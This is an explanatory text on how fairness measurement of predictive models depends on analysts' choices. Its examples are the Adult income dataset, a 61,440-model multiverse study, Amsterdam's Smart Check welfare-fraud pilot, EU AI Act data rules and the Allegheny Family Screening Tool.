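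The fairness measure was sensitive to chance. The paper calls it the equalised odds difference, but the formula in its appendix covers only true positive rates, which depend only on customers who opened a deposit. Model rankings were more stable when the researchers used the gap in selection rates, which includes every customer. Chance therefore probably explains part of the low correlation. Even so, a bank could not safely pick a model from a published fairness ranking without checking which version of the data and which groups the ranking used.

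### Where to draw the income line

Adult, the most popular data set in fairness research, raises a different problem. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted it from US census data and donated it to a public archive in 1996. Its label records only whether a person earned more than $50,000. This cutoff determines what a model learns to predict, whereas a bank applies its threshold to the score a model produces.

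*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the data to a 1994 survey. The median income that year was $26,000, and 76% of people earned less than $50,000, as did 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A model could therefore be right about 89% of women by predicting that none of them earned more than $50,000. A standard model was 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women. An auditor who compared only accuracy would conclude that the model worked best for Black people and women, who usually fare worse.

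Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with people's actual incomes and varied the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. Accuracy, the gaps between groups and the accuracy lost by closing those gaps all changed substantially. The researchers tested three fairness corrections, one applied to the data, one during training and one to the model's output. Equalising selection rates or true positive rates reduced accuracy much more when the threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. Hundreds of papers had used the $50,000 threshold, so their results may understate how much fairness corrections reduce accuracy at other thresholds.

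Closing one gap could also widen another. When the researchers equalised selection rates during training, the gap in true positive rates kept growing as they raised the income threshold. At the highest thresholds, so few people earned enough that the results were too uncertain to compare the corrections properly.

No income cut-off is obviously right, because the task does not come from a decision that anyone has to make. Ding and colleagues kept $50,000 in their main replacement for Adult so that researchers could compare new results with old ones, but they also provided other cut-offs. *FETA* (2022) used $30,000 because the earlier experiments had suggested that unfairness was most severe near that level. That choice is a demanding test of a fairness method, but it gives a poor estimate of how large the problem usually is. Testing several cut-offs would show whether a method works more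 generally.

### One task, 61,440 models

Other fields have the same problem. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which independent analysts re-examined 100 published social science findings, each at least five times, using the original data. Only 34% of the new analyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or the opposite effect. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis to deal with this variation. A researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice in the analysis, runs every combination and reports all the results.

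In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) applied the method to algorithmic fairness. They used one of the data sets that Ding and colleagues built to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. A health agency could use such predictions to direct information campaigns at people likely to lack it. The researchers varied nine choices.

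| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Inputs to leave out | None, race, sex or both |
| Racial groups to drop from training | None, the smallest, the two smallest, all but the two largest, or "some other race" |
| Rescale numerical inputs | Yes or no |
| How to record age | Exact age, ten-year bands, or three or four groups of equal size |
| How to record income | Exact income, $10,000 bands, or three or four groups of equal size |
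| How to code ordered categories | Separate yes-or-no columns or numbers |
| Type of model | Logistic regression, elastic net, random forest or gradient boosting |
| How to divide records into training and test sets | Purely at random, or keeping the same mix of insurance status, race or both |
| Cut-off | A score of 0.5, or treating the lowest 10% or 25% of scores as uninsured |

The options give 61,440 combinations (4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3). The researchers trained a model for each and measured the equalised odds difference between racial groups. The differences covered the whole possible range, from 0 (equal error rates) to 1.

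Fairness was only weakly related to performance. The equalised odds difference had a correlation of 0.149 with F1 and 0.192 with accuracy. A higher difference means a less fair model, so models that performed better were slightly less fair, but performance accounted for less than 4% of the variation in fairness. Many models with similar F1 scores had very different fairness scores, which suggests that a developer could often find a fairer model without giving up much performance. The researchers found a slight trade-off when they measured performance by balanced accuracy instead.

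A low equalised odds difference does not guarantee a useful model. A model that predicts the same thing for everyone has a difference of 0, because its error rates are identical in every group. Some of the models had an F1 score of 0, so they correctly identified none of the positive cases.

Simson and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in fairness was due to each choice.

| Choice or combination | Share of variation in fairness |
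|---|---|
| How to divide the records into training and test sets | 37.5% |
| The division and the cut-off in combination | 31.3% |
| The cut-off | 8.1% |
| Each other choice or combination | 0.8% or less |

The second row means that the effect of the cut-off depended on how the researchers split the records. Treating the lowest 10% of scores as uninsured produced the least fair models when the training and test sets had the same mix of insurance status. With the other three splits, it produced the fairest models on average. Dropping racial groups from training was not among the ten largest effects, alone or in combination.

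### How reliable are the shares?

The researchers calculated these shares by training another model to predict each fairness score from the nine choices, then dividing up the variation in its predictions. Rewolinski and colleagues, who include two researchers from the 2024 study, show that this method can rank choices incorrectly. They invented an example with three choices, each with two options. Switching either of the first two always changed accuracy by 5 points, but whether accuracy rose or fell depended on the option chosen for the other. Switching the third always changed accuracy by only 4 points, but the method ranked it as the most important.

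Their alternative, DECIDE, does not need a predictive model. It takes a group of results that differ in only one choice, measures how much they vary, and averages this over all such groups:

importance of a choice = average of the variance within each group

In the example, two results that differ by 5 points have a variance of 0.025² = 0.000625, and two that differ by 4 points have a variance of 0.02² = 0.0004. DECIDE therefore ranks the first two choices above the third. The error could be much smaller with 61,440 combinations, because the example's eight give a predictive model little to learn from. The original method may have underestimated the combined effect of the division and the cut-off, but that effect was already far larger than any effect ranked below the top three.

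The shares also depend on which options the researchers included. An agency that can afford to contact only 10% of people cannot choose to contact 25%, so some of the variation comes from comparing different programmes. Simson and colleagues do not claim that the same choices would matter most elsewhere.

### One model, 28 evaluations

A tester can also change the fairness score without changing the model. Simson and colleagues evaluated each of the 61,440 models in 28 ways. They compared either white people with everyone else or all nine racial groups with one another, and either kept or excluded smaller groups. They repeated these comparisons on seven sets of test records: everyone, the largest region, the region with the highest share of white people, Los Angeles, San Francisco, US citizens, and people without military service.

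For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the scores covered the full range from 0 to 1. The researchers looked closely at two models, whose equalised odds differences were 0.638 and 1.000 on all the test records with the nine groups kept separate. Both models scored a perfect 0 under at least one other evaluation.

A company could exploit this by running many evaluations and publishing only the most flattering one. Simson and colleagues call this fairness hacking, after "p-hacking", in which researchers vary an analysis until the result is statistically significant. Other researchers had already used the term for switching between fairness measures. In Simson and colleagues' version, the measure stays the same, so the manipulation is harder to notice. A report that a model has "an equalised odds difference of 0" could be accurate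 and still mislead readers who do not know which people the company tested it on.

### How much of the spread is noise?

The equalised odds difference is the largest gap between any two groups. Nine racial groups form 36 pairs, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the records. Even the full national file for 2018, with 1,138,289 records, would contain only about 114 people from that group. The use of Los Angeles and San Francisco as test areas suggests that the researchers used a smaller file. Only some of the group would be in the test set, and the measure is calculated separately for insured and uninsured people.

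Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of insured people in every racial group. If the test set has three insured members of the smallest group, there is a 28% chance that the model will be right about all three or wrong about all three. Either result creates a gap of at least 40 points between that group and a large one. With only one such person, the gap is always at least 40 points. Adding a small group can never lower the overall score, because the score is the largest gap between groups.

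Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis five times with different random seeds. The spread of scores and the importance of each choice were similar each time. The results therefore didn't come from one unusual run, but the spread could still be noise, because noise can produce a similar spread every time. Rolling a die 60 times, for example, gives roughly the same mix of numbers on each attempt, although every roll is random.

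Noise may also explain why the method of dividing the records mattered so much. If each run used only one random division per method, then all 15,360 models for that division were tested on the same people. One more or one fewer member of the smallest group among them could have changed thousands of scores together, and this would have looked like an effect of the method. Reruns would show a large effect each time, even if a different method came out fairest. Comparing which methods came out fairest in each run, as well as the size of the effect, would help to settle this.

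The 28 evaluations have the same weakness, and some make it worse by using only one city. Combining all the smaller groups generally gave lower scores, which the researchers interpret as a sign that combining hides unequal treatment. It can, as the example with Group C shows, but it also reduces noise, which would lower the scores too. The perfect scores of 0 are also suspicious, because large groups rarely have exactly the same error rates. Such a score may mean that the test set was tiny or that the model made the same prediction for everyone in it.

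The study establishes that a tester can get almost any score by choosing the evaluation, but not that 94.51% of the models could treat racial groups drastically differently. Noise makes this manipulation easier, because a company that runs enough tests will eventually get a good result by luck.

Dropping small groups would make the score more stable but hide how the model treats them. A tester can instead report how many people each error rate is based on and give a confidence interval. The census data cover every state and several years, so testers may be able to combine files to get more members of each group. Running all 28 evaluations on a fixed model also takes little compute. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the full set of results and warn developers against picking the combination with the best score.

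### Smaller multiverses and more data sets

Running more combinations does not always make a conclusion more reliable. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a multiverse analysis with 3.6 billion combinations. A critic argued that the analysis overstated uncertainty because most of the combinations were inferior. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that researchers have begun using AI to build multiverses, and that too many options, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects. A similar objection applies to some of the 28 evaluations, which exclude racial groups. Simson and colleagues included this practice because researchers use it, but they strongly advise against it.

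A developer may not need to test every combination of choices. When Simson and colleagues analysed a random 1% of their models, about 614, their estimates of each choice's importance had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The sample worked well for identifying the few choices with large effects, but poorly for ranking the many with small ones.

Another approach is to test fairness methods on more data sets and record how each was prepared. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) released FairGround, a collection of 44 data sets with software that downloads and processes them in a documented way. They tested seven fairness corrections and an uncorrected model on 136 combinations of data set and protected attribute, using five random splits of each, for a total of 5,440 models. No correction was consistently best, and many changed a score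 by no more than 0.01.

Documentation lets readers see how the data were prepared, but it does not establish which choices were right. Several of the corrections accept only two groups, so for these tests FairGround's software merged racial and other categories into a majority and a minority. The rankings therefore cannot show how well a correction works for a particular small group. The collection is also far from representative of the world, since nearly 60% of the data sets come from the United States.

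### Asking the public to choose

Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, asked members of the public to make some of the choices in the health insurance task. They explained the options in plain language on a citizen science website and recruited participants from around the world. Participants chose which racial groups to keep, whether to use race and sex as inputs, how to record income and whether to use a simple or complex model.

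These four choices allow 16,352 different models. Most of them come from the choice of racial groups, because there are 511 ways to keep at least one of nine groups. Adding four choices about evaluation brings the total to 784,896. If a large majority of participants reject an option, developers can remove every combination that includes it. The researchers report that participants' choices can be better than common practice among specialists, who routinely drop small groups, as the COMPAS papers show.

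But the model would not necessarily affect the participants. Someone in another country, for example, has little at stake in a prediction about low-income Americans. A majority could also approve an option that harms a small group, just as a majority of annotators can outvote the people a joke targets. The researchers therefore examined whether minority participants chose differently.

Public participation also suits some choices better than others. Participants can judge whether it is acceptable to leave Native Americans out of a fairness test. But they are unlikely to notice that a file contains 998 people who should not be there, and whether to remove those people should not be decided by a vote.

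## Reweighting the training data: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and passes anything suspicious to the city's investigators. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over this check. The city tested the model for bias before using it, found some, and tried to remove it by reweighting the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was biased again, but in the opposite direction.

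Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, published the most detailed account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, in 2025. Privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran tests the journalists had written and sent back totals for each group. The journalists saw no sign that the city had altered the numbers. But the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, so small differences between the figures may mean little.

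### A model of past investigations

Investigators can demand bank statements, call applicants in for meetings, and visit their homes. They find nothing wrong in more than half of cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also wanted to avoid repeating the national scandal over which the Dutch government resigned in 2021. The government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles.

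Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a score mainly by adding up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see which inputs raised it. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

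The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using the label "investigation worthy". It admitted that this label was open to interpretation. One employee might treat an unexplained bank deposit as a serious problem and another as an oversight. If staff had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the model would learn to do the same, as classifiers learned from annotators to treat African American English as offensive.

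The training data also differed from the city's usual caseload. More than half of the records had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Everyone in the data had already come under investigation, so it included few of the routine applications the model would later score.

### Which group was worse off?

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model.

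| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model appears to have treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four measures in the table. On the fourth, the false discovery rate, it appears to have treated Dutch applicants worse, because its flags on them were wrong more often. The false positive share is the proportion flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, which gives 34.58% × 39.60% ≈ 13.7% for Dutch applicants and 53.04% × 33.33% ≈ 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants. A larger share of non-Dutch applicants faced a needless investigation, despite their lower false discovery rate, because the model flagged a much higher proportion of them.

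Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group whose applications did not deserve investigation. That share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants, so the base rates were about 47% and 60%. With base rates this far apart, an imperfect model cannot equalise all the measures.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that each group should bear the same amount of this harm. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with the model's efficiency. But if that rate differs between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, a flag is more likely to be wrong for one group than for the other, and Lighthouse Reports notes that this could count as unequal treatment.

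The city's measure can hide unequal treatment of people who have done nothing wrong. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, then with the base rates above, it would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not deserve investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not. This gap mostly disappears if few applications in either group deserve investigation, because the people who don't deserve it are then almost the whole group, and the two percentages are nearly the same.

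### How reweighting works

The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled "investigation worthy" in the training data and more weight to other non-Western applicants. It did the opposite for Western applicants.

The computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders devised a standard formula for such weights. For each combination of group and label:

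weight = expected frequency ÷ observed frequency

The expected frequency is how often the combination would occur if the label did not depend on the group. Take two groups of 100 people, with 60 positive labels in Group A and 40 in Group B. Half of the 200 people have a positive label, so the expected number is 50 in each group.

| | Observed | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
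| Group A, negative | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Group B, positive | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Group B, negative | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |

After weighting, each group counts as 50 positives and 50 negatives. Amsterdam's weights adjusted the data in the same direction, though the city may have calculated them differently.

The weights can change a model even when group membership is not one of its inputs, because other inputs carry information about it. Suppose 80 people in Group A and 20 in Group B have several addresses on file, and that within each group, having several addresses makes no difference to the label. Among the 100 people with several addresses, 56 have a positive label (48 from Group A and 8 from Group B), compared with 44 of the other 100. A model would therefore learn to treat several addresses as suspicious. With the weights applied, the share of positives is 50% in both sets of people, so the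 number of addresses no longer helps predict the label. If addresses did predict problems within each group, the model could still learn that.

Whether reweighting corrects the data depends on why the labels differ. If caseworkers were harsher on non-Western applicants, reweighting undoes some of their bias. If these applicants really made more serious errors, perhaps because the forms were in a foreign language, reweighting masks a real difference in the data. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, studied other ways of adjusting data to resemble a fairer world, in which groups have equal base rates and fairness measures no longer conflict. They note that one can justify equal base rates by assuming that the real differences come entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection. Amsterdam could not easily check this assumption,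 because its label recorded the judgements of its own staff.

### From the test to the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After reweighting, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the city found that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny, according to the Pulitzer Center.

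Reweighting made other gaps worse, including the difference in false discovery rates, which grew substantially. Flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often, so this difference would be expected to grow if reweighting raised the evidence needed to flag a non-Dutch applicant and lowered it for a Dutch one. A better model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, even when base rates differ, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it calls it mathematically guaranteed.

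The false positive rate was already higher for full-time parents than for other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city did not notice, because its bias analysis did not cover parenthood. The gap may have widened because many of the Western applicants whose positive labels gained weight were parents, which would have led the model to rely more on inputs that parents tend to share.

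The city then piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the city's entry in the government Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The next table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
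| Reweighted model, in testing | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also failed on the city's other aims. The model sent more people to investigators, not fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

### Did reweighting cause the reversal?

Reweighting alone cannot explain the reversal, because the city used the reweighted model in both the test and the pilot. It may have contributed, since it shifts errors from non-Dutch applicants towards Dutch ones. Weights that balance the groups in one set of applications can overcorrect in another, and this is more likely if the city chose its weights by checking them against the same applications it used for testing. Reweighting is a poor explanation for the change by sex, because the city did not reweight by sex and the reweighted model still wrongly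 flagged men more often in testing.

Chance could account for part of the change, because the numbers are small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the numbers would be about 195 and 160, and chance would produce such a gap only about one time in 30. Chance is therefore a weaker explanation the more common wrongful flags were.

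The applicants may also have changed, since the test applications were more than a year older than the pilot ones. If Dutch applicants in 2023 had more addresses on file than those in 2021, for example, the model might have flagged more of them. The city could check for such changes by comparing the model's 15 inputs across the two periods.

The investigators' verdicts may have changed as well, because only the pilot's verdicts affected real people. Like the caseworkers' errors, the pilot's errors fell on Dutch people and women. Perhaps investigators are quicker to clear these applicants in live cases, which would make any screening method look biased against them. The city could test this guess by asking investigators to judge the same files with nationality and sex hidden.

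Lighthouse Reports thinks the 0.56 threshold was too low for the pilot because false positives had become much more common relative to missed cases. The unusual training data make this likely. For example, a model might flag 60% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, the model flags 300 correctly and 150 wrongly. If only 7% do, it flags 42 correctly and 279 wrongly.

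A low threshold would explain the extra investigations better than it would explain the reversal, because it increases wrongful flags in every group. It could still have contributed to the reversal if many Dutch applicants scored just above 0.56. The city could check this with its pilot data, because raising the threshold only removes flags, and investigators have already judged every application that would remain flagged. Rerunning the original model on the pilot applications would test reweighting more directly, but that model would flag some people whom investigators never checked.

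The cause of the reversal is unknown until someone runs these tests, but the pilot shows that balanced errors on old applications did not guarantee balanced errors on new ones.

### Fix the model or abandon it

Before the pilot, the city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, opposed it. In response to the council's comments, the city used fewer inputs and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council urged the city to end the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that running every application through an algorithm was disproportionate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that there was "too much emotion" in the group and that its members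 feared another scandal. His comments do not answer the council's argument about proportionality, which would apply even to an unbiased model.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned in a letter that reweighting to balance errors by nationality could still leave the model unfair to migrant women. Even if the city fixed that, the model might be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes, and such biases would be hard to detect. The result for parents supports his general point, since the city corrected one gap and widened another that it had not measured. Checks on ever smaller groups are also less reliable, because each rests on fewer people.

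After the pilot, de Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm had "enormous bias". The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at assessing applications.

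Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminated, but wishes the city had instead addressed the rising cost of living, paperwork and its distrust of claimants. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check and €35,000 on Deloitte.

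Berkers is right that ending the project left the caseworkers' bias in place. But the city could justify its decision without a double standard, because in the pilot the model caused more investigations, was little better at finding problems, and made errors that affected the same groups as the caseworkers' errors.

### What EU law requires of training data

The city ended Smart Check before the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. The law would probably treat a similar system today as high-risk. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that flags benefit applications for a human to investigate, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

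The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the Act's requirements for data used to develop high-risk systems. Developers must label, clean and otherwise prepare the data in a way that suits the system's purpose, and state what they assume the data measure. For Smart Check, that would have meant explaining what "investigation worthy" recorded and how consistently staff applied it. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developers would have needed a good justification for using a training set in which more than half the cases were positive.

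Developers must also examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. This duty applies especially when a system's outputs affect its later inputs, as could happen in a welfare office if the investigations that a model triggers become its next training data. Article 10 does not specify a fairness measure or a method of correction, so Amsterdam would still have had to decide whether to equalise the false positive share or something else.

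Testing for bias often requires information that privacy law protects. EU law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex, age or nationality as such. Article 10 originally contained an exception that let developers of high-risk systems use these data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a. It allows such use only where "strictly necessary" and sets six conditions:

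- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
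- The developer records why it needed these data and why others would not have worked.

The fifth condition could cause problems in a case like Amsterdam's, because a city that deleted applicants' ethnic data after a successful test would have to collect it again to detect a reversal in the pilot. The fourth condition seems to prevent a city from giving the records to outside auditors, although auditors could still send tests for the city to run, as Lighthouse Reports did.

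The 2026 regulation also extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, without requiring them to look for bias. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the Commission had proposed a looser test, "necessary", which Parliament and the member states' governments tightened to "strictly necessary". The digital rights network EDRi still objects in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on these data. The exception keeps its six conditions, but many more organisations can now rely on it.

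Article 4a already applies, but Article 10 does not yet bind developers of systems like Smart Check. The amendments postponed Article 10 for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards for helping developers comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covered quality management. Public authorities whose systems are in use before December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner.

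## Turning a child's risk into a family's score: the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Amsterdam abandoned its screening model after one pilot, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used one since August 2016. The county's child welfare hotline takes reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect. For other reports, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator to the family's home. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score to help them decide.

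The model estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will remove a child from home and into foster care within two years. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that the model uses records about everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, court and jail records and the child's birth record, but does not use race. The authorities decide whether to remove a child, so removal can be a biased label in the same way as health costs. The racial gap in the tool's output also grows after the model has finished, when the software turns several children's probabilities into one result for the family.

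### From a probability to a label

The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) runs the hotline. Allegheny County DHS (2024), in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, and the developers' reports describe four steps:

1. The model estimates a probability of removal for every child in the home.
2. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the children in the developers' test records, so a 20 means that a child's probability is in the top 5%.
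3. The software takes the highest score in the household.
4. If that score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number. The decision then defaults to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it.

A low-risk label also applies to households where every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. By default, these households are not investigated. In all other cases, the screener sees the highest score and decides freely. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

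The scores are ranks, so equal steps do not mean equal changes in risk. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in Colorado, reports a chance of removal of less than 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The last five steps add 34 percentage points, more than twice as much as the first fourteen. For Allegheny County, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' report on the second version, puts the chance at about 55% for a score of 20, so predicting removal for every child with the top score would be wrong nearly half the time.

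### Three children and one label

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights questions, published an audit of the tool. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* uses an invented family to explain the household rule. The family has three children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report to the hotline names the 5-year-old as the alleged victim. The county could show the screener any of the following.

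| What the county could show | Result for this family |
|---|---|
| Every child's score | 5, 10 and 18 |
| The alleged victim's score | 5 |
| The highest score | 18 |
| A label based on the highest score and the children's ages | High risk |

The county uses the last option. If the 15-year-old moved out and the other scores stayed the same, the screener would see a 10 and be free to choose, even though nothing about the 5-year-old had changed.

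The county counts every child because its staff must assess all the children in a home, whichever one the report names. This policy is older than the tool, and because of it, county documents call the choice of which child to list as the victim "somewhat arbitrary". Showing only the 5 would also understate the risk in the home, because the chance that a court will remove at least one of the three children is at least as high as the chance for the child most at risk.

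By design, 15% of children score 18 or above, but more than 15% of families do, because each family receives the highest score among its children. Larger families are more likely to include a child who scores that high. If siblings' scores were unrelated, 28% of families with two children and 39% of families with three would reach 18. The real increase is smaller because siblings share parents and family records, so their scores tend to be similar. In the developers' test, 23.8% of reports received the high-risk label. The county could keep using the highest score but rank each family against other families, so that 18 again marked the top 15%. That would reduce the number of high-risk labels, but it would not necessarily narrow the gap between racial groups.

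### Black and non-Black households

The county gave the auditors anonymised records, with about 800 variables, of reports made between 2010 and 2014. It also gave them the weights of the model it was using in July 2021. The developers' version of these records contained 82,211 entries for 46,507 children, because some children appeared in several reports. The auditors applied the weights to the test records to work out which label each household would have received.

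When children were scored individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black people received each score, except for scores of 1 and 20. Under the household rule, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households.

Like the county, the auditors counted a household as Black if the records listed at least one person in it as Black. Larger households are more likely to meet this definition and to include a child with a high score. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that reports involving Black children tend to involve more children. Household size does not fully explain the gap, though, because Black households had higher scores on average than non-Black households with the same number of children. Among reports that listed five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black ones.

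The auditors also questioned how the developers had tested the tool. The developers had checked the high-risk label by report as well as by child, but they generally reported the AUC for individual children, while screeners see one result per family and not each child's score. When the auditors measured performance by household, the AUC was sometimes lower, and false positives and racial gaps were sometimes larger.

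### Removing the juvenile probation records

The tool's inputs include whether anyone in the household has ever been on juvenile probation (court supervision of a young person accused of an offence), no matter how long ago. In the audit's data, 27% of reports about Black households involved someone with such a record, compared with 9% for non-Black households. The family in the example might be rated high risk because of the 15-year-old's probation record, even if the hotline call was about the 5-year-old's care.

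The auditors retrained the model without any juvenile probation data. Its AUC barely fell, from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with a probation record who were labelled high risk fell by over 10%. Most of these families still received the label, probably because other inputs, such as earlier contact with child welfare, also raised their scores.

The auditors also removed every input that recorded whether someone had ever been in a county system, such as the jail, and the AUC was again 0.737. Among reports with five or more people, this narrowed the gap in recommended investigations from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The model also used behavioural health records, which can reveal a disability. These records do not include families who pay for private treatment. Some people in the data had identical inputs except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record.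 Those with the record scored up to 3 points higher, which can be enough to move a family from a 15 to the high-risk label.

The probation records could help identify children at risk within the families that have them, even if they have little effect on the overall AUC, because those families are a minority. The county could check by comparing removal rates among families who would lose the high-risk label if the records were dropped with those among families who would gain it. There would be some of each, because the bands always put 15% of children at 18 or above. Dropping an input changes whom the county investigates much more than how many families it investigates.

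### Choosing between equally accurate models

Model multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate but treat individuals differently. A family that one of these models labels high risk and another does not is "flippable", a term Watson-Daniels and colleagues use for loan applicants.

Vaithianathan and colleagues compared LASSO, random forest and XGBoost models for the second version of the tool. LASSO, a form of regression that discards inputs that add little, kept 126 of 451. Random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees. The margin of error on each AUC was about 0.012, so the test could not show that any of the three models performed better than another.

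| | LASSO | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Reports labelled high risk | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Labelled reports followed by a removal | 47.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% |
| Share of all reports with a removal that the label caught | 53.7% | 56.6% | 57.4% |

For every 10,000 reports like those in the test, XGBoost would label about 240 more families high risk than LASSO would. About 77 of the extra reports would end in a removal, and the other 163 would not. Whether catching those 77 cases is worth investigating 163 more families depends on how much harm an unnecessary investigation does and how much a missed case does, and the AUC does not measure either harm.

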